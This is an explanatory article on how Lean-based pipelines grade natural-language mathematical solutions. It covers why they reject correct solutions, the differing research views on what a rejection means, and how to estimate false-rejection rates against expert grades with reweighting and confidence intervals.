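# How often Lean-based grading rejects mathematical solutions that expert graders accept

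## How a Lean pipeline grades a written solution

Lean-based grading uses a pipeline of programs to mark mathematical solutions written in ordinary language. The pipeline translates a solution, or only its final answer, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and then searches for a proof that Lean accepts. If it finds one, the solution passes. Developers use these verdicts to pick the best of several candidate answers, give students feedback and reward language models in training. A language model could do the marking by itself, but *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such judges share the failings of the models they mark and can credit plausible but wrong reasoning. Lean's check avoids that weakness, but a good solution may never become an accepted proof because the translation, the library of known results or the proof search falls short. A false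 rejection occurs when a pipeline rejects a solution that expert graders accept.

### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a proof assistant in which users state a theorem in a precise language and supply a proof detailed enough for a machine to check. Few users write out every detail. Instead they call tactics, small programs that build pieces of a proof, or leave the whole job to a language model. Nobody has to trust these helpers, because the kernel, a small program, checks each step of the finished proof against Lean's logic. The online explainer *What is the kernel?* connects this design to the "de Bruijn criterion", which lets anyone who wants to believe a proof ignore possible bugs in the search for it and rely on the checker alone. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions a soundness bug in the kernel. Such a bug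 lets bad proofs through, so it bears on wrongful acceptance more than on wrongful rejection.

Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. In August 2026 it had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated, from 770 contributors (Rothgang 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Experts audit the definitions and statements before they are added. A pipeline that needs the greatest common divisor can use the library's definition and basic properties. If the library lacks a concept that a solution uses, the pipeline has to build the definition itself or give up.

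According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a successful check shows that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement, given the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel has no access to the English text, so it can't check that the formal statement means the same thing. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, a short piece of Lean code stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The code compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A pipeline that used this translation would reject every correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

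Lean can also accept a mistranslation. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), an AI system translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" mistakenly writes "prime" for "odd". Lean compiles the result, and a proof of it would be a sound proof about primes. A Lean statement is faithful if it means the same as its source text, and a grader can learn about the solution only from a proof of a faithful statement.

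### One problem, stage by stage

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem from a collection of high school competition mathematics. Two numbers have a least common multiple (LCM) of 3720 and a greatest common divisor (GCD) of 8. One of them is 120, and the task is to find the other. The two-line solution uses the fact that the product of two numbers equals the product of their LCM and GCD, which is 3720 × 8 = 29,760. Dividing by 120 gives 248.

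*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) splits the grading of a written solution into four stages: extracting the answer, translating into Lean, compiling, and searching for a proof. Magenta, a system by Leang and colleagues, checks the translation's meaning before searching for a proof.

The pipeline first extracts the final answer from the solution, because Lean can prove statements but can't answer questions. Here it extracts 248 and turns "what is the other?" into "show that it is 248". If it extracts 29,760 by mistake, the correct solution can no longer pass.

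Next the autoformalizer, a model that translates mathematical language into Lean, writes the statement. A correct version is:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem other_number (x y : ℕ) (hx : x = 120)
    (hgcd : Nat.gcd x y = 8) (hlcm : Nat.lcm x y = 3720) :
    y = 248 := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers and three named assumptions about them. The conclusion follows the last colon before `:=`, and `sorry` marks where the proof will go. If the autoformalizer leaves out the assumption about the GCD, y could be 31, since the LCM of 120 and 31 is also 3720. The theorem is then false and cannot be proved, even though the solver made no mistake.

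Lean then compiles the statement, which tests only its form. Lean parses the text, looks up every name and checks that the types match. Names are case-sensitive, so an autoformalizer that writes `Nat.LCM` instead of `Nat.lcm` causes an error, and a pipeline that does not retry will reject the solution because of a capitalization mistake.

A statement that compiles goes to the faithfulness judge, a language model that compares it with the original problem. When Leang and colleagues switched their judge off for the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition, 45.5% of the proofs that the pipeline returned certified a wrong answer. With the judge on, none did. The percentages imply only five wrong proofs out of eleven, so the exact figure means little. Judges also err in both directions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own filter can discard faithful statements. In the present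 example, an overly strict judge might reject the theorem because it shows only that no number other than 248 is possible, not that 248 itself meets the conditions. That would be a mistake, because 248 does meet them and the problem takes for granted that an answer exists.

When the judge rejects a translation, Magenta requests a new one, up to a fixed limit. Using one openly available autoformalizer, Leang and colleagues obtained an accepted statement for about 42% of the AIME problems on the first attempt and about 68% within six attempts. The last problem took around 120 attempts. A limit of six would have excluded nearly a third of the problems before proof search began.

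The prover, a model or program that searches for a proof within a fixed budget, now has to replace `sorry`. Three lines are enough here:

```lean
  have h := Nat.gcd_mul_lcm x y
  rw [hgcd, hlcm, hx] at h
  omega
```

The first line retrieves the library's theorem that the GCD times the LCM equals the product of the numbers. The second substitutes the known values, leaving 8 × 3720 = 120 × y, and `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, finishes the proof. Although this proof is short, the automated prover that Zhou and colleagues used in 2024 could not prove the statement directly. It succeeded only when guided by their system's line-by-line translation of the written solution. A true and faithful statement can therefore go unproved because the prover reaches its search limit. These limits vary widely. On AIME 2026, Magenta's openly available prover needed about 300 internal calls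 for the median problem and up to about 3,000 for the hardest.

Finally, the pipeline returns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof of the approved statement, and 0 otherwise. Most pipelines add rules against cheating. Magenta rejects a proof if it alters the statement, contains `sorry`, adds an axiom or uses `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of a calculation done by compiled code. The last rule is prudent, but a correct solution gets 0 if its only formal proof uses that tactic.

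A solution can receive a 0 for several reasons. Bourigault and colleagues label each case as proved, compiled but unproved, failed to compile, ran out of time, or never translated, and only proved cases earn the reward. A pipeline's coverage is the share of cases that reach a usable Lean statement, or a finished proof. When coverage is low, many of the zeros carry no information about the mathematics.

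### Final-answer and proof-level pipelines

The example shows a final-answer pipeline, which took the number 248 from the solution, stated a theorem about it and generated its own proof. Lean did not check the solver's argument. Suppose a student had instead written, "Double the known number and add the GCD: 2 × 120 + 8 = 248." This rule is nonsense, but the extracted answer is the same, so the Lean statement and the reward would be the same too, whereas an expert who marks the reasoning would fail the student.

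Leang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with longer solutions. Magenta's prover receives the written reasoning as a plan, but Lean checks only the resulting theorem. The system formally proved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but there was still a gap between the written explanation and what Lean had verified. The team added another language model that flags a written solution as incomplete when the explanation and the proof do not support the same conclusion.

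A proof-level pipeline translates the steps of the argument and checks each one. For an algebraic step, the line before becomes the assumption and the line after becomes the conclusion, e.g. "if 3720 × 8 = 120 × y, then y = 248". The bogus doubling rule would now fail, since nothing in the problem implies it. However, the pipeline must not fill gaps in the student's argument. *FaithSieve* (2026) points out that if a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c does not establish either step. A powerful prover may get past a gap in the student's reasoning by using a different argument. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback tool for undergraduates and treats this kind of silent repair as a failure of the system. The tool cuts a proof into the smallest self-contained claims, separates assumptions (which a student may introduce freely)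 from assertions, and marks each assertion according to whether Lean could verify it.

When a pipeline demands a verified version of every step, a single failed step is enough to reject a correct solution. Suppose a student justifies the product rule in the LCM problem with two overlapping circles of prime factors, where the overlap is the GCD and the whole figure is the LCM. Most teachers would accept that, but the picture may contain no formula for an autoformalizer to translate, and the pipeline will then reject the entire solution. Longer proofs are more likely to fail this way. If each step of a correct proof independently had a 95% chance of passing, a twenty-step proof would pass only 36% of the time.

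The wording of a proof also affects the result. Hu (2025) found that *StepProof*, an early system that checks proofs sentence by sentence, gave better results after small manual edits to fit the proofs to its step-by-step format. When a step fails, the error message seldom shows why. The tutoring system in *LeanTutor* (2026) adds each translated step to the earlier ones and compiles them together. If the only error is that the proof is unfinished, the system treats the step as correct. Any other error may come from a wrong step or a bad translation.

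### Early systems, 2024–2025

The method is recent, but the systems described here used models far weaker than those of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues worked with Isabelle, another proof assistant. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem, tried ten times to formalize each one, kept a solution if any attempt succeeded, and took the most common answer among those they kept. On grade-school word problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 67.2%, for a plain majority vote, to 79.4%. Leaving out the translated solution steps lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points on the three competition subjects they tested, so most of the benefit came from checking the answer. A correct solution that failed to formalize was only left out of the vote, and if every solution failed, the system went back to the plain majority vote.

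Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *FANS*, brought the final-answer design to Lean and kept a similar fallback. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, gave each step of a solution one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. They warned that a correct step can go unproved because the translation is faulty or the proof search is too short, and that geometry and combinatorics can be hard to express in Lean. They therefore did not reject a solution over one failed step, but used a small neural network to produce a score from the whole sequence of states.

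*Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used Lean's verdicts in place of human feedback to train models. If two model answers both passed, they became examples to imitate. If one passed and Lean refuted a step of the other, the model was trained to prefer the first. The method treated a refuted step differently from a translation that would not run, a distinction that a reward of only 1 or 0 loses. Translations that would not run went back for up to five rounds of repair, which raised the share that ran from 60% to 87%. Even so, a correct answer with a mistranslated step could become an example of what to avoid.

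### Counting agreement with experts

Measuring how often a pipeline rejects good solutions requires work that experts have also graded. The counts below are invented.

| | Pipeline accepts | Pipeline rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts accept | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Experts reject | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

The 30 solutions in the top row that the pipeline rejected are the false rejections. The false-negative rate is the share of expert-accepted solutions that the pipeline rejected, 30/120 or 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of expert-rejected solutions that the pipeline accepted, 4/80 or 5%. With real data, both rates are sample estimates with a margin of error. Overall agreement is still fairly high, at 166/200 or 83%, even though the pipeline rejected a quarter of the correct solutions.

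The share of the pipeline's rejections that are mistaken can differ greatly from its false-negative rate. Here 30 of the 106 rejections were mistaken, or 28%, which is close to the false-negative rate. But if the same pipeline, with the same two rates, graded a harder batch in which experts accepted only 20 of 200 solutions, it would wrongly reject 5 of the 20 and rightly reject 171 of the other 180. Under 3% of its rejections would then be mistaken, although a correct solution would still have a one-in-four chance of being rejected.

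## Three views of what a Lean rejection means

In everyday use, a pipeline grades solutions that no expert has marked, so nobody knows which of its rejections are mistaken. Researchers disagree about how to handle these rejections. Bourigault and colleagues would leave a rejected solution ungraded. Leang and colleagues would look for the fault, repair it and rerun the check. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, expects language models to keep grading most written proofs directly, without Lean.

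### A missing proof is missing evidence

Bourigault and colleagues call a missing proof "a heterogeneous event, not a mathematical label", because a 0 can come from a bad translation or an exhausted search as well as from a wrong answer. They warn that anyone who treats it as a label will mark correct reasoning as wrong and may train models on misleading signals.

On this view, a failing grade needs evidence of its own, such as a proof that the answer is wrong. In the LCM problem, Lean can prove that the other number is not 31, which would justify failing a solution whose answer is 31. *FaithSieve* describes a system built this way, in which each check ends as passed, refuted or inconclusive. The result is trusted only to the extent that the Lean statement is faithful. The faithfulness score is √(P × C) × H, where P measures how well the statement keeps the assumptions, C how well it keeps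 the conclusion, and H how faithful it is as a whole. All three lie between 0 and 1. If a translation of the LCM problem loses one of its three assumptions and is otherwise perfect, P is about 0.67 and the score can't exceed 0.82. When a score falls below a set threshold, the system rewrites the statement.

Bourigault and colleagues are just as wary of trusting a single proved answer. Suppose that a model solves the LCM problem many times, and that most of its solutions give 248 and a few give 31. For 31, the autoformalizer writes only that the LCM of 120 and 31 is 3720, which is true and easy to prove. For 248, it writes the full theorem, and the prover runs out of time. Lean's log then contains a proof for 31, which is wrong, and none for 248, which is right. They prove that in such a case the log alone cannot certify the proved answer, because either answer could be correct given the same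 log. The grader has to determine whether the rival answer is correct, make an assumption that rules it out, use outside information or abstain. Their system abstains unless the proved answers cover enough of the sampled solutions and the leading proved answer is far enough ahead of the most common unproved one.

Abstaining is harder when the verdict determines a training reward. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) train a model by sampling several solutions to each problem and asking Lean to verify only the most common answer. If Lean verifies it, the solutions with that answer earn 1. If not, they call the check inconclusive and acknowledge that the answer may be right. The model learns from the difference between each solution's reward and the group's average, so giving every solution 0 would teach it nothing about that problem. Rewarding the most common answer could reinforce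 a shared mistake, so they penalize that answer and shift reward towards the others.

Suppose six of eight solutions to the LCM problem give the correct answer, 248, one gives 31 and one gives 29,760, and Lean fails to prove the theorem for 248. The most common answer's share is α = 3/4. Under their formula, each correct solution receives −cα(1 − α), or about −0.19c, and each wrong one receives cα², or about +0.56c, where c is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The inconclusive check therefore pushes the model away from the right answer. Giving every solution 0 would have been a true abstention, but the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

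### A rejection is a fault to repair

Leang and colleagues agree that a rejection can come from bad mathematics or bad Lean, but conclude that the pipeline should determine which. In Magenta, a language model reads the whole failed attempt and labels the error MATH or SYNTAX. If the label is SYNTAX, the prover tries again using Lean's error message, while the solution, answer and Lean statement stay fixed. If the label is MATH, the model that wrote the solution revises it. The pipeline also retries rejected translations, so it stops without success only when it has used all its allowed attempts.

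Probability supports this approach. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A prover with a one-in-ten chance per attempt would find a proof within 30 attempts 96% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when p is 0, so Leang and colleagues also rely on feedback. An error message can lead the prover to a proof it would never have found by starting over.

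Leang and colleagues also sketch a limit on the number of failed rounds. If each failure rules out a fraction γ of the remaining wrong answers, the number of failures is at most the logarithm, base 1/(1 − γ), of the number of possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with γ = 1/2 about ten rounds would be enough. They don't know the real value of γ. The limit also depends on useful feedback, but a failure caused by bad Lean code could lead the model to drop the right answer.

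This argument suits a problem solver better than a grader. Magenta may rewrite its solution after a MATH label, but a grader has to judge the solution it received. For a grader, the MATH label is the failing grade, and a language model, not Lean, assigns it. Leang and colleagues call Magenta's output a "soft" certificate because it depends on the faithfulness judge, and they regard autoformalization as the main remaining obstacle.

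*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) gives reason for optimism about that obstacle. Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, used AI agents to formalize several long papers, some in about two days each, and reports that translating research mathematics into Lean went from possible to easy in six months. One agent maps how the results depend on each other. The most important statements are then written in Lean and frozen, so no agent can later swap them for easier ones. Cheap models write most of the code, and stronger ones clean it up. If graders can use the same methods, many of today's false rejections are temporary, and the rest depend largely on how much computing a grader will pay for.

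Armstrong's task is easier than grading in one respect. When a theorem has several published proofs, the agents first look for the one most convenient to formalize. A proof-level pipeline has to check the solver's argument, however awkward it is in Lean.

### Most proofs are better graded in natural language for now

Grayzel accepts that Lean gives trustworthy guarantees but expects people to grade most proofs in natural language until Lean covers the breadth of research mathematics. Some people who build autoformalization systems also see gaps in Lean's coverage. Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that "for many areas, the building blocks are still missing in Lean" and that the company could not yet formalize proofs in those areas. Armstrong's experience suggests that agents can supply much of the missing material themselves, but that doing so takes hundreds of thousands of lines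 of code for a single paper, which is a lot to write for one grade.

Cost is central to Grayzel's argument. Researchers who compare mathematical models have to use the same judge throughout a study, so they pay for it in every experiment. A system that improves its own proofs needs a verdict on every revision. Grayzel therefore asks whether cheap language models can replace expensive ones as judges, and finds that the best cheap models agree with human graders about as often as the expensive ones do. The comparison does not include a Lean pipeline.

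Each of Grayzel's judges reads the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof, then scores the proof on the seven-point scale of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where 6 or 7 is a pass. Nothing has to be translated into Lean, so a proof can't fail because of a missing definition or a miscapitalized name. A judge can also give credit for an argument that is hard to express in Lean, such as the overlapping circles of prime factors. With several judges, the user can require all of them to pass a proof or accept a majority vote. Requiring all of them lets fewer bad proofs through but rejects more good ones.

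A panel of judges gives less certainty than Lean. Grayzel writes that "agreement is not verification", and even the strictest panel passed some proofs that human graders had failed. The judges also had a correct solution to compare against, and Grayzel claims nothing about grading without one. That is a serious restriction for training on new problems, which may not have a written solution yet, whereas Lean needs no reference solution.

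The two methods can also work together. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a natural-language grader trained on proofs that Lean has checked. A proof is labeled correct in the training data if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it. The trained grader then marks each numbered step of an English solution correct or incorrect. Lean's failures can no longer directly cause a rejection, but such a grader learns from few correct proofs of the kinds that Lean handles badly, so it may be less reliable on them.

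### Can a faithful translation be guaranteed?

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In the first, the AI receives a faithful Lean statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the statement. In the second, it has to preserve the meaning of the whole text, including the argument. They argue that only the second task can show that a written proof is correct.

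One of their examples is a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked a chatbot to translate this argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) notes that comparing the two theorem statements cannot reveal such a swap, because both proofs are of the same theorem. Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where an estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives and the closest Lean theorem uses five.

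Their theorem concerns a harder obstacle. Imagine a textbook that lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with integer coefficients. For one of them, p, the author defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. N does not exist for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Lean will accept a careless translation anyway, because its function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty.

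A faithful translator therefore has to determine whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, when k is at least 9, no program can decide this for every polynomial on the list. Even a program that could solve the halting problem (tell whether any given program will eventually stop) would fail. The question is this hard because it asks whether there is an n such that every choice of the x's fails. They construct harder and harder versions, without limit, by adding more layers of "there is" and "for every".

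The theorem rules out an autoformalizer that always responds, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none exists. One that sometimes declines to respond could still avoid every mistranslation, but it would have to decline infinitely many texts that do have a faithful translation. Otherwise, it could be turned into a method for listing every polynomial for which N exists, which the theorem implies is impossible. A pipeline that scored those refusals as 0 would reject sound mathematics.

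None of this gives an error rate, because the theorem is about the worst cases in an infinite family, and infinitely many failures can still be a tiny share of the total. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers. The textbook problems and competition questions that pipelines grade rarely contain a definition like that of N. When one does, an expert who can't tell whether N exists has no good reason to accept the solution either, so the case should seldom count as a false rejection. The concrete examples that Bastounis and colleagues give are all of the opposite error, in which Lean accepts a translation that shouldn't be trusted.

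A Lean rejection may be more informative in narrower fields. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) presents a system that turns written proofs in Euclidean geometry into Lean proofs that follow the original argument. The goal is for a gap in the argument to show up where it occurs, instead of the prover silently filling it.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which measurement can help to answer.

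- Are expert grades the right standard? Grayzel scores judges by their agreement with human graders. Bourigault and colleagues and Leang and colleagues mostly compare final answers with a reference, which leaves the quality of the reasoning unmarked.
- How large is the false-negative rate? If it is very small, treating a rejection as a failing grade does little harm. Guo and colleagues provide one direct measurement, from experts who reviewed students' proofs alongside their tool's verdicts.
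- Which stage causes the false rejections? More attempts can help a prover that ran out of time, but they won't help it prove a false translation.
- Is the rate falling? Armstrong's account suggests that it should be, at least where translation is the bottleneck. Bastounis and colleagues reply that no improvement will make translation reliable in every case, and that mistakes become harder to spot as Lean proofs grow longer.
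- What rate can a training reward bear? Occasional false rejections scattered at random may only slow learning. If they fall mainly on one subject or one style of argument, the model may learn to avoid it.

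## Designing the comparison and computing the rate

A false-negative rate applies only to the pipeline, budget and set of solutions used to measure it. A newer version of Mathlib may contain a definition that an older one lacked, and a longer search may find a proof that a shorter one missed. If a team wants others to be able to interpret its rate, it has to choose the pipeline, budget and solutions before it sees any results.

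### Fixing the pipeline and choosing the solutions

The team should record the versions of Lean and Mathlib, the exact models that serve as autoformalizer, faithfulness judge and prover, their prompts and sampling settings, and every limit on attempts, tokens and time. It should also record the hardware, since a proof that takes 50 seconds on one machine may exceed a 60-second limit on a slower one. Using online services can make results vary too. Grayzel used openly available models through a service that sent each request to one of a changing pool of hosts, and agreement with human graders moved by a few points between runs. Grayzel advises anyone who needs a reproducible number to pin one host and log which host answered.

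Any tuning has to use problems outside the test set, because an autoformalizer that has learned to state a problem correctly will do better on every solution to it. Grayzel chose the judges on 200 solutions and tested them on a separate 200, but both samples came from the same 30 problems, which is too much overlap for a Lean pipeline. It also helps to write down predictions before grading. Before grading the last 600 solutions, Grayzel predicted that requiring all three cheap judges to pass a proof would beat the other voting rules. It only tied with them, and the written prediction made that result hard to play down.

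The solutions should resemble the ones that the pipeline will grade. They should come from several solvers, because solutions from a single model share habits of style, and from several fields, because some kinds of mathematics are harder to express in Lean. If a pipeline wrongly rejects 10% of correct algebra solutions and 60% of correct combinatorics solutions, its overall rate is 35% when the correct solutions divide evenly between the two fields and 20% when four-fifths of them are algebra. The simplest safeguard is to draw solutions at random within each field and solver, publish the rate for each field, and weight the fields to match the intended use.

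### Grading without the verdict

Experts should grade each solution without seeing Lean's verdict, the Lean code or the solver's name. A grader who knows that Lean rejected a proof will look harder for a mistake. The grade has to come from people because the team judges Lean against it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for automated grading of university-level proofs, considered using Lean as its standard but chose expert annotation, partly because an expert is needed to notice when a formal proof proves the wrong statement.

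*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading procedure that a team could copy. Its 13 judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of national selection for it. In a pilot, four of them graded about 300 proofs, and a second judge regraded about 35% of these. The organizers used the disagreements to tighten the instructions. Across the project, about 10% of proofs got a second grade. Judges wrote a justification for every grade, and could abstain or mark a grade as uncertain.

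Partway through their study, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing the judges an AI-written summary of possible errors in each proof. They found no sign that the summaries biased the grades, but withheld them in experiments where the same AI model also chose between proofs. A comparison with Lean should leave such summaries out, since the language models in the Lean pipeline may miss the same errors as the model writing the summaries.

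If the experts give marks from 0 to 7, the team has to decide in advance which marks count as correct. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defines 7 as fully correct and rigorous and 6 as almost correct with minor errors. It notes that most olympiad solutions score either 5 to 7 or 0 to 2, so the exact position of a cut-off in the middle of the scale would affect few of them. The choice between 6 and 7 matters more. Suppose 300 solutions score 7 and 40 score 6, and a pipeline rejects 60 of those scoring 7 and 30 of those scoring 6. The false-negative rate is 60/300, or 20%, with a cut-off of 7, and 90/340, or 26%, with a cut-off of 6. Grayzel used 6. For a proof-level pipeline, 7 is easier to defend, because a system that checks every step ought to reject a proof with a small error in it. The team can publish both rates as long as it has named the main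 one beforehand.

For a final-answer pipeline, experts should mark the answer and the argument separately. Dekoninck and colleagues found that only 59.5% of the solutions in which OpenAI's o3 model reached the right answer also contained a correct proof. A pipeline that accepts the solutions with flawed proofs is working as intended, but it will have a high false-positive rate when compared with grades for the whole proof.

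### Problems that Lean cannot yet express

Some correct solutions fail because nobody could state the problem in Lean without first writing a large amount of missing library code. The end-to-end rate counts these as false rejections. The conditional rate covers only correct solutions to formalizable problems, so it excludes them from both the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose experts accept 428 solutions and the pipeline rejects 140 of them, including all 60 that concern problems Lean cannot yet express. The end-to-end rate is 140/428, or 33%. The conditional rate is 80/368, or 22%. If u is the share of correct solutions that concern inexpressible problems, then

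end-to-end rate = u + (1 − u) × conditional rate,

which here is 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.22 ≈ 0.33.

Someone deciding whether to use the pipeline as a grader or a training reward needs the end-to-end rate, because a student or model whose solution is rejected gets a 0 whatever the reason. A developer choosing between two provers learns more from the conditional rate, since no prover can help with a problem that has no Lean statement. Someone who plans to screen out problems that can't be stated in Lean also needs the conditional rate, along with the share of problems the screen will remove.

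The conditional rate is easy to distort, deliberately or by accident, if the pipeline itself determines which problems are formalizable. Bourigault and colleagues obtained a Lean proof of at least one candidate answer for 28% of problems when the autoformalizer was a general coding model, and for 79% when it was a model specialized in Lean. If each system's denominator included only the problems it had handled, the weaker system would be tested on a smaller and probably easier set, and might well score better. Lean experts who do not know the pipeline's results should therefore decide which problems are formalizable. They need a rule, such as counting a problem if they can write a faithful statement of it using the chosen version of Mathlib and at most 50 lines of new definitions.

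### Why both piles need grading

Because expert time is expensive, a team looking for false rejections will be tempted to have experts grade only the solutions the pipeline rejected. Guo and colleagues avoided this by having experts review all 137 proofs in their study, but few teams can do that with thousands of solutions.

Suppose a pipeline grades 1,000 solutions, accepting 300 and rejecting 700. Experts grade a random 100 from each group and find that 96 of the accepted solutions and 20 of the rejected ones are correct.

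| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solutions | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Graded by experts | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct among those graded | 96 | 20 | 116 |
| Solutions that each graded one represents | 3 | 7 | |
| Estimated correct solutions | 288 | 140 | 428 |

Each graded solution represents 3 solutions if it came from the accepted pile and 7 if it came from the rejected pile. With these weights, the pipeline rejected an estimated 140 of 428 correct solutions, a false-negative rate of about 33%.

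The rejected pile alone gives 20%, which is the share of rejections that are wrong. Pooling the 200 grades without weights gives 20/116, or 17%, which isn't useful because it depends on the team's decision to grade equal numbers from piles of different sizes. A team that has graded only rejected solutions can still set a lower bound on the false-negative rate if it knows the size of the accepted pile. Here, at most 300 accepted solutions are correct, so the rate is at least 140/440, or 32%. When Lean's acceptances are nearly always right, the bound is close to the true rate.

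Medical researchers call the underlying problem partial verification bias. Doctors often confirm a cheap test with an expensive one, but mostly for patients whose cheap test was positive. In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) analyze data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan, of whom 471 also had the definitive test. Among those 471, the scan appeared to miss 2.5% of people with coronary artery disease. Doctors gave the definitive test to 30% of patients with positive scans but only 3% of those with negative scans, and correcting for this difference by reweighting raised the estimated miss rate to 18%.

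The correction they use is the calculation in the table. If A and R are the numbers of accepted and rejected solutions, and a and r are the shares that experts find correct in each sample, then

false-negative rate F = R·r / (A·a + R·r).

When experts grade gₐ accepted and gᵣ rejected solutions, the standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, is

F(1 − F) × √[ (A + R)/(A·R) + (1 − a)/(a·gₐ) + (1 − r)/(r·gᵣ) ].

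In the example, the terms under the square root are 0.0048, 0.0004 and 0.0400. The standard error is 4.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 9 points (1.96 × 4.7) and the rate probably lies between 24% and 42%.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the rejected solutions. Grading 200 more of them would reduce the margin to about 6 points, while grading 200 more accepted solutions would hardly change it. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) studies algorithms that search health records for uncommon conditions, and recommends checking every positive result and a random sample of the negative ones. That makes sense when positives are few, but Lean's acceptances can be numerous and are usually correct, so a modest sample of them is enough.

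Tang and colleagues also test a refinement that uses early grades to find the groups where missed cases concentrate, then samples those groups more heavily. In their simulations, it helped when missed cases were concentrated and made little difference otherwise. For Lean, the natural way to group solutions is by the pipeline's failure labels. Solutions whose statement compiled but went unproved may include many more correct ones than solutions that were never translated.

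Reweighting works only if, among solutions with the same verdict and other recorded facts, the choice of which to grade does not depend on whether they are correct. Abstentions can break this condition. An expert may give up on a long, convoluted proof that is correct, and Lean may reject the same proof because of its length. When experts abstain, the team should calculate the rate twice, counting the abstentions first as incorrect and then as correct. In the example, if experts had abstained on 5 of the 80 solutions that Lean rejected and experts did not mark correct, the rate would be between 33% and 38%, before allowing for sampling error.

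### Putting an interval around the rate

If experts graded every solution in a collection, or a simple random sample of them, the rate needs no reweighting. It is the proportion of expert-accepted solutions that Lean-based grading rejected, so the sample size n is the number of solutions the experts accepted, not the number they graded. The method used to compute a 95% confidence interval would produce an interval containing the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

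The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the sample size. It fails when p is close to 0 or n is small. If a pipeline accepts all 30 correct solutions in a sample, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 30 solutions are too few to show that the pipeline never rejects a correct one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found that, with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

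The Wilson interval asks, for each possible true rate, whether the observed rate would be a surprising result, and keeps the rates for which it would not. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For no rejections in 30 correct solutions, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the true rate at which a result as high or higher would have the same chance. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is wider as a result. For 20 rejections in 100 correct solutions, Wilson gives 13.3% to 28.9% and Clopper–Pearson 12.7% to 29.2%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson for most purposes. Clopper–Pearson suits a team that has to guarantee an upper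 limit on the rate.

Sample size matters much more than the choice between these two. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026), a classifier finds 88% of the cases that humans marked positive, so its false-negative rate is 12%. The Wilson interval for that rate is 9% to 16% with 300 cases marked positive, and 4.5% to 28% with 30.

### How many solutions, and from how many problems

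To estimate a rate near p with a margin of d, a team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

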